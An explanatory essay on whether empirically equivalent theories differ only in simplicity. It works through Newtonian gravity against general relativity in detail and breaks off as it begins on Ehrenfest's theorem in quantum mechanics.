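# Do empirically equivalent theories differ only in simplicity? Newtonian gravity and general relativity, classical and quantum mechanics as test cases

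## What does it mean for two theories to be empirically equivalent?

In the philosophy of science, two theories are empirically equivalent when they agree about everything that anyone could observe, at any time or place. Observation cannot favour either theory, so anyone who prefers one must have another reason, and the reason people usually give is simplicity. Many also make the broader claim that only simplicity can decide between two theories that fit the same facts.

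Fitting curves to data makes the claim seem natural. Infinitely many curves pass through ten measurements plotted on a graph. An eleventh measurement rules out infinitely many of those curves but still leaves infinitely many, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* explains. People draw the smooth curve, and if asked why, they can say little more than that it's the simplest. Some philosophers have made this preference a principle. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simplicity* links a long tradition of defending simplicity a priori, before any evidence comes in, to the belief that nothing else can bridge the gap between data and theory. Richard Swinburne, a contemporary philosopher in that tradition, holds that simplicity is itself evidence for truth.

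But two curves that share ten points usually differ at an eleventh. They fit only the facts collected so far equally well, and an experimenter who can take another measurement doesn't need to ask which curve is simpler. How much we need simplicity to choose between theories depends on what "fit the same facts" means.

### The four theories

Two pairs of physical theories make good test cases because the older theory in each pair still gives excellent results over a wide range of conditions, even though physicists have replaced it as their best account of nature.

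Newtonian gravity, which Isaac Newton published in 1687, treats gravity as a force. Every body pulls on every other instantly across empty space, and the pull grows with their masses and weakens with distance. In this theory, space is flat and matter has no effect on it.

General relativity, Albert Einstein's theory of 1915, does not treat gravity as a force. Matter and energy curve spacetime, the four-dimensional union of space and time, and a freely falling body follows the straightest path the curvature allows. Changes in gravity spread at the speed of light.

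Classical mechanics is the general theory of motion that grew out of Newton's laws, and Newtonian gravity is one of its applications. In classical mechanics, a body has a definite position and momentum (mass times velocity) at every moment, and these values, together with the forces on it, determine how it will move afterwards.

Physicists worked out quantum mechanics in the 1920s, and it replaced classical mechanics for atoms and their parts. It assigns probabilities to the possible results of a measurement. On the usual account, a particle never has a determinate position and a determinate momentum at the same time. No interpretation of the theory is free of problems, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Realism and Antirealism*.

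### Three relations behind one word

The loosest sense of "equivalent" is agreement within a domain, where two theories give the same predictions, to a stated precision, for a restricted range of conditions. For example, one theory might say that the ground is a flat plane, and another that it is the surface of a sphere the size of the Earth. If a surveyor marks out a triangle with sides of ten kilometres, the flat theory predicts that its angles add up to exactly 180 degrees, and the spherical theory predicts about a fifth of an arcsecond more (an arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree). An instrument that reads to the nearest arcsecond will not detect the difference. But if the triangle runs from the North Pole down to the equator, a quarter of the way round it, and back up to the Pole, its angles add up to 270 degrees on the sphere, and the flat theory's prediction is wrong by 90 degrees.

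Two theories can also agree exactly within a domain. *Underdetermination in Classic and Modern Tests of General Relativity* (Wolf, Sanchioni and Read, 2023) describes a non-relativistic theory of gravity whose predictions for the classic solar-system tests are identical to those of general relativity, but which differs from it on gravitational waves.

In a 2011 article on realism, the philosopher John Worrall distinguished data equivalence from empirical equivalence. Two theories are data equivalent if each, together with its auxiliary assumptions, entails all the data gathered so far. Auxiliary assumptions are the extra claims a theory needs before it yields any prediction, such as claims about how a telescope works or how many planets there are. Empirical equivalence is much stronger, because it requires the theories to agree on every possible observation, whether or not anyone ever makes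 it.

Theories of light give an example of data equivalence. Newton held that light consists of small particles, while Christiaan Huygens held that it is a wave in a medium called the ether. Both theories explained refraction, the bending of light as it passes from air into water. Tulodziecki (2025), in *Underdetermination and Theoretical Virtues*, reports that the equivalence lasted almost a hundred years, until the "white spot" experiment revealed the bright spot that the wave theory predicts at the centre of a small disc's shadow. The theories also disagreed about the speed of light in water, which nobody could yet measure. Newton's theory predicted that light travels faster in water than in air, and the wave theory predicted that it travels more slowly. Léon Foucault compared the two speeds in the nineteenth century and found that light travels faster in air.

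Pierre Duhem, a French physicist and philosopher, warned against reading too much into that result. Foucault's measurement contradicted the combination of the particle theory and its auxiliary assumptions, and Duhem thought physicists could have built a particle optics that agreed with Foucault if they had cared to. A determined defender can therefore usually restore data equivalence after a bad result. Worrall accepts this but denies that the repaired theory thereby earns equal support, because adjusting a theory to fit a result is different from predicting it.

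Empirical equivalence is harder to define, because one must first say which part of a theory concerns observation. The logical positivists, whose movement began in Vienna and Berlin after the First World War, tried to identify that part by its vocabulary. They counted two theories as equivalent if both had the same theorems containing only observational words such as "blue". Since they took those theorems to be a theory's literal content, they regarded equivalent theories as the same theory in different words.

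Bas van Fraassen thought that restricting a theory's vocabulary fails to isolate the observable part of the world, because a speaker can use everyday words to assert the existence of something nobody can see. In *To Save the Phenomena*, he writes that the restriction leaves "a hobbled and hamstrung description of its entire domain".

Van Fraassen instead defines empirical equivalence in terms of models. A model of a theory is a structure that satisfies the theory's laws, in effect one way the world could be if the theory were true. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a model that contains both billiard balls and molecules. The balls, with their properties and the relations among them, form the model's empirical substructure. Two theories are empirically equivalent if, for every model of either theory, the other has a model whose empirical substructure matches it object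 for object and relation for relation. The rest of the two models may differ in any way, so theories that are equivalent in this sense can contradict each other about molecules.

### A universe at rest and a universe in motion

Van Fraassen's best-known example of exact equivalence comes from Newton. Newton believed in absolute space, a fixed and immaterial backdrop to all motion, and so believed that every body has an absolute velocity as well as its velocities relative to other bodies. Suppose that the universe as a whole is at absolute rest. Now suppose that everything in it moves, on top of whatever else it is doing, at a constant velocity v in one direction. (Van Fraassen states the example in terms of the solar system's centre of gravity, which changes nothing in the reasoning.)

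The two suppositions predict the same observations. If a body has position x at time t in the resting universe, it has position x + vt in the moving one. The distance between two bodies is the difference between their positions, so the added vt cancels out. Every velocity rises by the same v, so relative velocities stay the same. Accelerations do not change, because v is constant. If forces depend only on relative positions and relative velocities, the forces are the same too, and Newton's law that force equals mass times acceleration holds in the moving universe exactly when it holds in the resting one. Clocks, planets and pointers on dials therefore behave identically in both. Since v can take any value, Newton's theory has infinitely many such rivals.

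Manero, Muciño and Okon (2026), in *On the detection of absolute velocity in a Newtonian universe*, object that this proof is incomplete. The calculation shows that relative quantities stay the same. To conclude that nobody could detect absolute velocity, one must also assume that only such unchanging quantities can register a measurement, which they argue is the point in question. They also construct a law of attraction whose strength varies with absolute velocity but which still obeys Newton's third law and treats all places and directions alike. Both points are logically sound, but neither makes absolute velocity detectable, and Manero and colleagues do not claim that it is. Their paper shows that the equivalence requires both that forces depend only on relative quantities and that instruments record their results in relative quantities. The second condition holds for any record that consists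 of a pointer reading or ink on paper.

This may not be a choice between two theories. According to *Rethinking Newton's Principia* (2016), absolute space singles out one velocity, absolute rest, as special, while the laws of motion single out none. Absolute rest therefore plays no role in the physics. But acceleration makes it hard to simply discard absolute space. Newton pointed to the water climbing the sides of a spinning bucket as evidence that rotation is real and has visible effects, and absolute space seemed necessary to say what the water rotates relative to.

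Acuña explains in *Artificial Examples of Empirical Equivalence* how a later structure, neo-Newtonian or Galilean spacetime, removes the obstacle. In this spacetime, it is meaningful to ask whether two events happen at the same place only if they are simultaneous. Places therefore don't persist through time, and there is no absolute velocity. Acceleration can still be defined without referring to absolute space. To find a particle's average acceleration over an interval, one takes an unaccelerated frame in which it is at rest at the start and another in which it is at rest at the end, then divides the velocity of the second frame relative to the first by the time elapsed. The theory can therefore still explain why the water climbs the sides of the bucket. But the resting universe and the moving universe are now the same universe described in two ways, because they differed only in absolute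 velocity.

Acuña concludes that the example shows a superfluous assumption within one theory, not a rivalry between two. That seems right for this case, but the conclusion may not extend to every exactly equivalent pair, because in other pairs the part on which the theories disagree may not be superfluous.

### Transient and permanent underdetermination

Empirical equivalence is a relation between the predictions of theories, whereas underdetermination concerns what the evidence entitles someone to believe. Underdetermination is transient when current evidence does not decide between rival theories but possible evidence would, and permanent when no evidence that will ever be available could. Newton's and Huygens's theories of light were transiently underdetermined. So are several current accounts of the early universe. Wolf and colleagues mention inflation, bouncing cosmologies and string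 gas cosmology, which make different predictions but are all consistent with present observations. The resting and moving universes would be a permanent case if they counted as rivals.

Many authors call the two kinds weak and strong. The term "permanent" can mislead, because Wolf and Read (2025), in *Navigating permanent underdetermination in dark energy and inflationary cosmology*, follow J. Brian Pitts in reserving it for theories whose predictions differ but can come arbitrarily close to one another. For example, a theory in which some particle has no mass may have rivals in which the particle has a tiny mass, and however precise the measurement, a small enough mass will go undetected. Such theories are not empirically equivalent, but it may be that no experiment will ever distinguish them.

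Neither data equivalence nor exact equivalence is enough to establish underdetermination. The same data may support one of two data-equivalent theories more than the other, as Worrall holds of repaired theories. Exact equivalence leaves the choice permanently underdetermined only given a further assumption about what counts as a reason for belief.

### Realists, constructive empiricists and the argument between them

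Scientific realism is the view that the success of our best theories gives us reason to believe they are at least approximately true, including their claims about things nobody can observe. A realist who accepts atomic theory believes that atoms exist. Realists often add that the success of science would be a miracle if its theories were not roughly right.

Van Fraassen's constructive empiricism is the best-known alternative. Its adherents agree with realists that a world exists independently of our minds and that talk of electrons means what it appears to mean. But they hold that accepting a theory involves believing only that it is empirically adequate. Van Fraassen, as quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructive Empiricism*, defines a theory as empirically adequate if what it says about observable things and events is true. Believing this is still bold, since it covers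 observable events that no one has witnessed. Van Fraassen counts Jupiter's moons as observable, because a person could travel close enough to see them unaided, and electrons as unobservable. A constructive empiricist can use Newton's theory without holding any opinion about the absolute velocity of the universe.

Critics reply that believing a theory's predictions about the future already goes beyond the evidence, so it looks arbitrary to believe only what the theory says about observable things. Van Fraassen accepts that believing these predictions is a risk, but answers that it is the smallest risk that lets us make full use of our theories.

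Underdetermination supplies one of the main arguments against realism. In the form that Tulodziecki and many others discuss, it has two premises:

1. Every theory has empirically equivalent rivals that are logically incompatible with it.
2. Empirically equivalent theories are equally believable.

If both premises are true, the evidence never gives anyone a reason to believe a theory over all its rivals. The first premise requires the rivals to be incompatible because compatible ones might be variants of the same theory, in which case the realist would not have to choose between them.

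*The underdetermination of theory by data* (2012) quotes W. V. O. Quine, who expected wide agreement with something close to the first premise: "Theory can still vary though all possible observations be fixed." Agreement has been patchy. André Kukla offered a recipe for turning any theory T into an equivalent rival, namely the claim that T's observable consequences are true but T itself is false. P. Kyle Stanford answered that such recipes only revive Descartes's demon, who deceives us about everything, and raise no special difficulty for science. Larry Laudan and Jarrett Leplin objected that instruments improve and auxiliary assumptions change, so observations may later distinguish theories that look equivalent today. Defenders of the premise can reply by comparing whole systems of belief, auxiliary assumptions included, or by claiming only that a theory has some equivalent rival at each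 time, not always the same one. Both replies keep the premise possible without showing that it is true. The few worked examples, mostly from highly mathematical physics, fall well short of showing that every theory has an equivalent rival.

The second premise has opponents too, including philosophers who think simplicity or explanatory power can make one of two empirically equivalent theories more credible than the other.

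Neither test pair supports the first premise. Newtonian gravity and general relativity predict different orbits for Mercury, and classical and quantum mechanics make different predictions about the atom. Newton's and Einstein's theories predict nearly the same fall for an apple, but a realist can accept any amount of agreement within a domain. Stanford thinks the realist faces a different problem, which doesn't require exactly equivalent theories. Scientists have repeatedly failed to think of alternatives that the evidence of their day supported just as well, and they may be failing now. This is recurrent transient underdetermination, and how serious a problem it is depends on the historical record.

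### What people mean by simplicity

If simplicity is to decide anything, it matters which simplicity. Sober (2026), in *Ockham's Razor*, describes a family of principles behind the familiar advice to prefer the simpler theory. The main senses are these:

- Few adjustable parameters: the theory contains few numbers that scientists must set by fitting it to data.
- Few kinds of entity: the theory posits few sorts of thing, as materialism posits matter where dualism posits matter and minds.
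- Few individual things: the theory posits a small number of objects, whatever their kinds.
- Short laws: the basic principles are few and concise, a quality that philosophers often call elegance.
- Easy calculation: people can work out predictions with little effort.

Having few parameters is connected to evidence that scientists can check. Extra parameters let a theory fit existing data more closely, but, as Sober points out, such theories often predict new data worse. The length of a law depends on notation, and a clever choice of symbols can make almost anything look short. *A not-too-simple solution to Goodman's New Riddle of induction* (2025) addresses this problem by measuring the shortest statement of a theory's assumptions across all its equivalent formulations. Ease of calculation is useful, but it is hard to see why the laws of nature should be easy for us to calculate with.

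These qualities can conflict. When Uranus strayed from its calculated orbit in the 1840s, John Couch Adams and Urbain Le Verrier posited an eighth planet, Neptune, which added an object to the solar system but left Newton's laws as short as before. In other cases only one quality changes. The moves from Ptolemy's astronomy to Copernicus's and then to Kepler's reduced the number of free parameters, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Simplicity* counts them as gains in elegance because they did not reduce the number of objects or kinds of object that astronomers posited.

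Advice to prefer simplicity may also concern either which theory scientists should work with or which they should believe, and advice about belief needs a much stronger defence. Sober distinguishes two forms of the latter: a "razor of silence", which recommends having no opinion about a superfluous posit, and a "razor of denial", which recommends believing that it does not exist. For example, someone who declines to say how fast the universe moves through absolute space applies the razor of silence, while someone who adopts neo-Newtonian spacetime as the true structure of the world applies the razor of denial and says that there is no such speed.

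## Where do Newtonian gravity and general relativity agree, and where do they part?

Newton's and Einstein's predictions for a falling apple differ by roughly one part in a billion. Newtonian gravity explains the fall by a force, and general relativity explains it by the shape of spacetime. Their predictions are still close because, when gravity is weak, bodies move slowly, and the sources of gravity hardly change, Einstein's equations reduce to Newton's plus small extra terms. Calculating those terms gives the difference between the two theories' predictions.

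### From curved spacetime to Newton's equations

In general relativity, the geodesic equation describes how a freely falling body moves:

d²x^μ/dτ² + Γ^μ_νλ (dx^ν/dτ)(dx^λ/dτ) = 0

Here x^μ stands for the body's four coordinates, one of time (x⁰ = ct, where c is the speed of light) and three of space. The proper time τ is the time recorded by a clock that travels with the body. The connection coefficients Γ^μ_νλ describe how the straightest possible paths bend relative to the coordinate grid. An index that appears twice in a product is summed over all four coordinates. In flat spacetime with ordinary coordinates, every Γ is zero and the equation reduces to the condition that the body does not accelerate.

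The Γs come from the metric, g_μν, which converts differences in coordinates into actual times and distances. Einstein's equation relates the metric to matter:

R_μν − ½R g_μν = (8πG/c⁴) T_μν

The left side measures curvature, with R_μν and R computed from the metric and its first and second derivatives. On the right, T_μν contains pressure, stress, and the densities of energy and momentum, and G is Newton's gravitational constant.

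Suppose that the metric is close to that of flat spacetime, that bodies move much more slowly than light, and that the matter producing the field has little pressure and barely changes in the time light takes to cross the region.

For a slow body, c dt/dτ is close to c, while the rates of change of its three spatial coordinates are tiny by comparison. Of the sixteen products in the geodesic equation's sum, only the one with ν = λ = 0 matters. Its coefficient is Γ^i_00, where i stands for any of the three directions of space. In a static field this coefficient depends only on how the time component of the metric, g_00, varies from place to place. Write g_00 = −(1 + 2Φ/c²), where Φ is so far just a label for the small departure from flatness. Then Γ^i_00 = (1/c²)∂Φ/∂x^i, and the geodesic equation becomes

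d²x^i/dt² = −∂Φ/∂x^i

This is Newton's law of motion for a body in a gravitational potential Φ. The body accelerates down the slope of the potential. Its mass doesn't appear in the equation, so all bodies fall at the same rate.

Einstein's equation simplifies in a similar way. For slow matter with little pressure, the only large component of T_μν is the energy density ρc², where ρ is the density of mass. The corresponding component of curvature, R_00, is approximately ∇²Φ/c², where ∇²Φ is the sum of the second derivatives of Φ along the three directions of space. After some rearrangement, Einstein's equation sets R_00 equal to 4πGρ/c², so

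∇²Φ = 4πGρ

This is Poisson's equation, the nineteenth-century form of Newton's law of gravitation. Its solution outside a spherical body of mass M is Φ = −GM/r, where r is the distance from the body's centre. The slope of that potential gives an acceleration of GM/r², which is the inverse-square law.

Poisson's equation contains no time derivatives, so when a mass moves, the potential changes everywhere at once, as in Newton's theory. The derivation of this equation from general relativity neglects the time that changes in gravity take to spread. The resulting error is very small when light crosses the relevant distance in much less time than the source takes to move appreciably.

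### How large the differences are

The size of the neglected terms depends on two numbers. GM/(rc²) measures how strong gravity is at a distance r from a mass M, and v²/c² measures how fast a body is moving. The two are about equal for a body in orbit, because v² must be close to GM/r for gravity to hold the body there. Mercury, for example, travels at an average of 47 kilometres per second, so its v²/c² is about 2.5 × 10⁻⁸.

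| Place | Mass M (kg) | Distance r (km) | GM/(rc²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earth's surface | 6.0 × 10²⁴ | 6,371 | 7 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Mercury's orbit | 2.0 × 10³⁰ (the Sun) | 57.9 million | 2.6 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Sun's surface | 2.0 × 10³⁰ | 696,000 | 2.1 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Surface of a typical neutron star | 2.8 × 10³⁰ | 12 | 0.17 |

In Newton's theory, the solid surface of a body of mass M and radius r pushes up on someone standing on it with a force of GM/r² per unit of mass. In general relativity, the force is that figure divided by √(1 − 2GM/(rc²)). The correction is less than one part in a billion on the Earth, but on a neutron star it can add about 24 per cent.

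How much the two theories' predictions differ depends on the ratio of an object's mass to the distance from it, not on the kind of object. If the Sun collapsed into a black hole of the same mass, Mercury would stay in its present orbit, and Newton's theory would describe that orbit as well as it does now.

### Mercury's perihelion

Mercury's orbit is an ellipse, and the perihelion is its point nearest the Sun. To find out what general relativity predicts for it, one solves Einstein's equation outside a spherical mass, which gives the Schwarzschild solution, and then solves the geodesic equation in that spacetime. Wolf and colleagues give the result in terms of an effective potential. The planet's distance from the Sun changes as if it were a ball rolling in a valley whose height at each r is

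V(r) = −GM/r + L²/(2r²) − GML²/(c²r³)

where L is the planet's angular momentum divided by its mass. The term −GM/r is Newton's attraction, and L²/(2r²) is the barrier that stops an orbiting planet from falling into the Sun. Newton's theory has both. The inverse-cube term appears only in general relativity and adds a little attraction, which grows quickly at short distances.

Astronomers simplify the orbit by working with u = 1/r as a function of the angle φ that the planet has swept out. Newton's theory then gives

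d²u/dφ² + u = GM/L²

which has the same form as the equation for a weight bobbing on a spring. Its solution is u = (1 + e cos φ)/p, where e is the eccentricity of the ellipse (zero for a circle), a is half its longest diameter, and p = L²/(GM) = a(1 − e²). Since cos φ repeats exactly after one full turn, the ellipse closes and the perihelion stays where it is.

The inverse-cube term changes the equation to

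d²u/dφ² + u = GM/L² + 3GMu²/c²

The new term is tiny, so it is accurate enough to evaluate it with Newton's solution. Squaring that solution gives 1 + 2e cos φ + e² cos² φ. The constant and the squared cosine alter the shape of the orbit very slightly and in the same way on every circuit. But 2e cos φ varies in step with the planet's own oscillation, and like someone pushing a swing at the right moment, it has an effect that builds up. It adds a piece to the orbit that grows with φ:

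u ≈ (1/p)(1 + e cos φ + eεφ sin φ), with ε = 3GM/(c²p)

For small ε, cos φ + εφ sin φ is nearly the same as cos[(1 − ε)φ]. The planet therefore returns to perihelion when (1 − ε)φ = 2π, slightly after completing a full turn. The excess angle per orbit is 2πε, or

6πGM/(c²a(1 − e²))

In *When effective theories predict*, Wells (2011) does the same calculation for any inverse-cube addition to Newton's potential and shows that the perihelion must then advance. Closed elliptical orbits are a special feature of the inverse-square law, and small changes to the law generally stop orbits from closing.

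For the Sun, GM/c² is 1.477 kilometres. *The advance of Mercury's perihelion* (Berche and Medina, 2024) gives Mercury's semi-major axis a as 57.91 million kilometres and its eccentricity e as 0.2056, so a(1 − e²) is 55.46 million kilometres. The formula yields 5.02 × 10⁻⁷ radians per orbit, or a little over a tenth of an arcsecond. Mercury completes 415 orbits in a century, which makes the total 43 arcseconds per century. The formula has no parameter that can be adjusted to fit Mercury's perihelion.

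Astronomers on Earth see a much larger advance, and most of it has nothing to do with relativity. Berche and Medina reproduce the accounts drawn up by the astronomer G. M. Clemence:

| Source of the advance | Arcseconds per century |
|---|---|
| Slow turning of the Earth's axis, which shifts the reference direction | 5,025.6 |
| Pull of Venus | 277.9 |
| Pull of Jupiter | 153.6 |
| Pull of the Earth | 90.0 |
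| Pull of the other planets | 10.0 |
| Total from these causes | 5,557.2 ± 0.9 |
| Observed | 5,599.7 ± 0.4 |
| Remainder | 42.6 ± 0.9 |

In 1915 Einstein calculated that general relativity adds 43 arcseconds per century to the advance of Mercury's perihelion. The observed remainder, which Newtonian gravity left unexplained, was then 45 ± 5, according to *Tests of General Relativity* (2017). A later calculation puts the relativistic contribution at 42.98, well within that error.

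The size of the disagreement depends heavily on which quantity one compares. *Computational Physics* (2015) expresses the relativistic effect as a correction to the inverse-square force, and at Mercury's average distance the correction is about 7 parts in 100 million. This is far too small to notice in the planet's speed over a single day. But Mercury's perihelion advances by about 574 arcseconds per century, excluding the apparent shift caused by the slow change in the direction of the Earth's axis, and Newton's theory fails to account for 7 per cent of that advance. The correction is easier to detect here because the Sun's inverse-square pull contributes nothing to the advance, and because the correction's effect accumulates over time.

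### Light and clocks

The assumption of slow motion fails completely for light, even where gravity is weak. Newton might have treated a ray of light as a stream of particles moving at speed c and passing the Sun at a distance b. Adding up the Sun's sideways pull on each particle along its whole path gives a sideways velocity of 2GM/(bc). Dividing this by c gives the angle of deflection, 2GM/(c²b), which is 0.875 arcseconds for a ray that grazes the Sun's edge.

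In general relativity, the Sun's mass affects both the time part and the space part of the metric. A weak field multiplies the time part by 1 + 2Φ/c² and the space part by 1 − 2Φ/c². In coordinates that treat all directions of space alike, a body that crosses the Sun's pull at right angles with speed v then has a sideways acceleration of

(1 + v²/c²) × the Newtonian value

In the factor 1 + v²/c², the 1 comes from the time component of the metric and the v²/c² from the curvature of space. For Mercury, the curvature of space changes the acceleration by only a few parts in 100 million. For light, v²/c² equals 1, so the curvature of space contributes as much as the time component and the deflection doubles to 4GM/(c²b), or 1.75 arcseconds. As Wolf and colleagues explain, the Newtonian calculation in effect includes only the time component.

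In 1911, four years before he completed general relativity, Einstein published a value for the deflection of light that matched the Newtonian one. He expected space to remain flat at this level of approximation. According to *Einstein's Intuition* (2006), he was amazed to find from his new equations in November 1915 that it did not, and he told his friend Michele Besso so.

The time part of the metric also makes clocks run at different rates. In Newton's theory there is one universal time, and every good clock keeps it. In general relativity, a clock at potential Φ with speed v records

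dτ/dt ≈ 1 + Φ/c² − v²/(2c²)

seconds for each second of the coordinate time t. Since Φ is more negative close to a mass, a clock low down runs slower than one higher up. Imagine a lamp at the foot of a tower sending light to the top. The field does not change, so every wave crest takes the same coordinate time to climb, and the crests arrive as far apart in t as they set out. But the clock at the top records more time between one crest and the next than the clock at the foot does. An observer at the top therefore counts fewer crests per second, and the light looks redder.

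Near the ground, clock rates differ by about 1.1 parts in 10¹⁶ for each metre of height, because of the same Φ that makes an apple fall. In the derivation of Newton's law of motion, the apple accelerates because g_00 varies with height, and g_00 also sets the rate of a clock. So in general relativity, even Newtonian gravity is an effect of time passing at different rates in different places. The variation is easy to see in a falling apple because the equation of motion multiplies the slope of Φ/c² by the large factor c², whereas a clock's rate depends on Φ/c² itself.

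### How precision sets the shared domain

GM/(rc²) and v²/c² are both greater than zero wherever matter gravitates and moves, so Newtonian gravity and general relativity agree only approximately. The range of cases in which they agree depends on which quantity is measured and how much error is tolerated, and it shrinks as measurements improve.

General relativity predicts that clocks on Global Positioning System (GPS) satellites run at a different rate from clocks on the ground, while Newtonian gravity predicts no difference. The satellites orbit about 26,600 kilometres from the Earth's centre at 3.9 kilometres per second. Their clocks gain about 46 microseconds a day because of their height and lose about 7 because of their motion, a net gain of between 38 and 39 microseconds a day. A cheap quartz watch can drift by half a second a day, more than ten thousand times as much, so quartz watches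 could not reveal the disagreement between the two theories at that height. The satellites carry atomic clocks, for which 38 microseconds a day is a large error. GPS works by timing signals that travel at the speed of light, and light travels more than 11 kilometres in 38 microseconds. Engineers therefore set the clocks to tick slightly slow before launch.

The satellites' height and speed are the same in both comparisons, so whether the two theories measurably disagree about the orbit depends on the clock's precision. The best optical clocks can now detect a height difference of a centimetre or less, so the theories' predictions measurably differ even for clocks on two shelves in the same laboratory.

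Longer observation, like better instruments, can reveal differences between the two theories. Mercury's extra advance is only 0.43 arcseconds a year, but it adds up to 43 in a century. If someone had proposed general relativity in 1750, astronomers probably could not have distinguished it from Newton's theory, so the choice would have been transiently underdetermined. Urbain Le Verrier reported the unexplained part of Mercury's motion in 1859, using observations that went back many decades.

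Newton's law of gravitation contains G but not c, so it has no quantity like GM/(rc²) to mark where gravity becomes too strong for the law to be accurate. Wells argues that physicists could still have expected deviations from Newton's law, because they should treat any law as the leading term of a longer series, and almost any further term would make Mercury's perihelion advance. That is a good reason to have expected some effect, but calculating its size without guesswork requires general relativity.

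### What it means to say that one theory reduces to the other

Physicists say that general relativity reduces to Newtonian gravity, while philosophers usually say that Newtonian gravity reduces to general relativity. Both mean that general relativity explains why Newtonian gravity, though false, works so well. *On the Reduction of General Relativity to Newtonian Gravitation* (Fletcher 2019) describes the aim as an argument, drawing on both theories, that if general relativity is adequate, Newton's theory must also be adequate within certain limits of error and a certain range of application.

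Fletcher considers the derivation from weak fields and slow motion too narrow to serve as such an argument. It concerns test bodies far from an isolated source, in one chosen set of coordinates, and we learn little from it about the rest of what general relativity allows. Showing that individual formulas, such as the one for momentum, take their Newtonian form at low speeds is also too narrow. Physicists have a more systematic method, the post-Newtonian expansion, which adds corrections in order of size. It is very useful in practice, but nobody can guarantee that the series converges in every case, and it relies on coordinates that may suit only a small region.

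A more general approach compares whole spacetimes, which is hard because the two theories come in different mathematical forms. As *The Newtonian Limit of Geometrostatics* (2012) explains, the usual equations of Newtonian gravity depend on the choice of coordinates, while those of general relativity do not. Jürgen Ehlers addressed this in 1981 with what he called frame theory, which contains both general relativity and Newton-Cartan theory, a version of Newtonian gravity in which gravity is curvature of spacetime and not a force. Every spacetime in frame theory has one metric for time, another for space, and a constant that relates them. If the constant is 1/c², the spacetime belongs to general relativity, and if it is zero, to Newton-Cartan theory. *Editorial Note to: On the Newtonian Limit of Einstein's Theory of Gravitation* (2019) stresses that the framework covers solutions as well as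 equations, in that a family of spacetimes that obey Einstein's equation can converge on a Newtonian one as the constant goes to zero.

In a diagram with time running upwards, the paths that light can take from an event form a cone, and nothing can travel outside it. Malament (1986), in *Gravity and Spatial Geometry*, describes how these cones open wider and flatten as the speed of light increases. In the limit, they lie along a stack of sheets, each of which is the whole of space at one moment.

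Malament allows the cones to flatten at different rates in different places, and to wobble as they do so, provided that they finally lie along such sheets, that distances within the sheets are well defined, and that the densities of mass and momentum and the stresses in matter remain finite. Then the time between two events no longer depends on the route a clock takes from one to the other, so time becomes absolute, as Newton thought. Einstein's equation turns into a form of Poisson's equation. Space also has to be flat, because this form of Poisson's equation makes one measure of each sheet's curvature, the Ricci curvature, equal to zero, and a three-dimensional space without Ricci curvature has no curvature at all. This result surprised Malament, since Euclidean geometry looks like a separate assumption that Newton could have dropped. In Malament's phrase, the limit "squeezes out" the curvature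 of space, which doubles the bending of light in general relativity.

The physicist Fritz Rohrlich raised an obvious objection to this in 1989. The speed of light is constant, so a sequence in which it grows without bound describes imaginary worlds, and it's not clear how facts about those worlds could explain why Newton's theory works in ours. Fletcher's answer is to change the unit of length from one spacetime in the sequence to the next, so that light has the same speed in all of them. A given path then represents slower and slower motion, and a given mass a weaker and weaker field. Read this way, the sequence describes situations in our own world in which v²/c² and GM/(rc²) become smaller and smaller. So the abstract limit and the practical approximation depend on the same two ratios, which seems to me the right way to understand the limit.

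Fletcher shows that whether spacetimes converge to a Newtonian one also depends on which quantities must converge. A sequence of spacetimes can approach a Newtonian one at every point, yet contain a spike in the time metric that grows taller and narrower along the sequence. The time recorded by a clock carried through the spike then never converges to the Newtonian value. Fletcher therefore requires the spacetimes to converge uniformly across any bounded region, so that such clock readings converge too. Schwartz and von Blanckenburg (2024) extend the limit to observers' frames of reference. A frame converges to a Newtonian one if its spatial axes do not rotate indefinitely as the limit approaches and its velocity relative to a fixed observer settles to a definite value.

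*Would Two Dimensions be World Enough for Spacetime?* (2017) points out that sequences of relativistic spacetimes that meet the conditions converge on Newtonian ones, but that this does not give each relativistic spacetime a single Newtonian counterpart. Nor does it show that every Newtonian spacetime is the limit of some relativistic sequence. Fletcher conjectures that every one is, but the 2019 paper leaves the question open. The limit also fails in a spacetime with one dimension of space and one of time. There the left side of Einstein's equation is zero whatever the metric, so the equation cannot connect curvature with matter.

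### Newton's theory or Newton-Cartan theory?

Strictly, the limit of general relativity is Newton-Cartan theory, as *The Classical Limit of Teleparallel Gravity* (2024) and Malament both hold. Space becomes flat in this limit, but spacetime can still be curved, and a falling apple still follows the straightest path through it. To recover Newton's own theory, one has to split that motion into the straight line the apple would follow without gravity and a force that pulls it away from that line.

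The limit guarantees that some such division exists, but not that the force is the slope of a potential, as it is in Newton's theory. That also requires ruling out a certain kind of rotation of the universe as a whole. An isolated system surrounded by empty space, where gravity fades with distance, meets this requirement, and the solar system is close enough to this for Newton's theory to work there. An isolated system also has a natural standard of unaccelerated motion, set by bodies far from all the others. A universe filled evenly with matter has no such bodies, so the gravitational force depends on which observers are counted as unaccelerated, although every galaxy moves in the same way whichever observers are chosen.

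## Where do classical and quantum mechanics agree, and where do they part?

The ratios GM/(rc²) and v²/c² show how closely Newton's and Einstein's theories will agree about a planet's orbit. Agreement between classical and quantum mechanics about a moving body depends on more factors. Planck's constant has to be small compared with the scale of the motion, but the body's quantum state, which of its properties someone measures, how much time passes, and what the body interacts with also matter.

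### Ehrenfest's theorem

Quantum mechanics describes a particle by a wave function, ψ. For a particle moving along a line, |ψ|² at a point x gives the probability, per unit of length, that a measurement will find the particle there. Between measurements, ψ obeys Schrödinger's equation:

iħ ∂ψ/∂t = −(ħ²/2m) ∂²ψ/∂x² + V(x)ψ

Here i is the square root of −1, m is the particle's mass, V(x) is its potential energy, and ħ is Planck's constant divided by 2π, or 1.05 × 10⁻³⁴ joule-seconds.

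This equation describes a wave, not a body on a path. In 1927 Paul Ehrenfest derived a result from it that looks much more like Newton's laws. *Ehrenfest's Theorem Revisited* (2019) describes it as the first to show that classical physics can emerge from quantum physics as an approximation. Let ⟨x⟩ and ⟨p⟩ be the average position and momentum that one would find by measuring many particles in the same state, and let F(x) = −dV/dx be the classical force at x. Then

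d⟨x⟩/dt = ⟨p⟩/m and d⟨p⟩/dt = ⟨F(x)⟩

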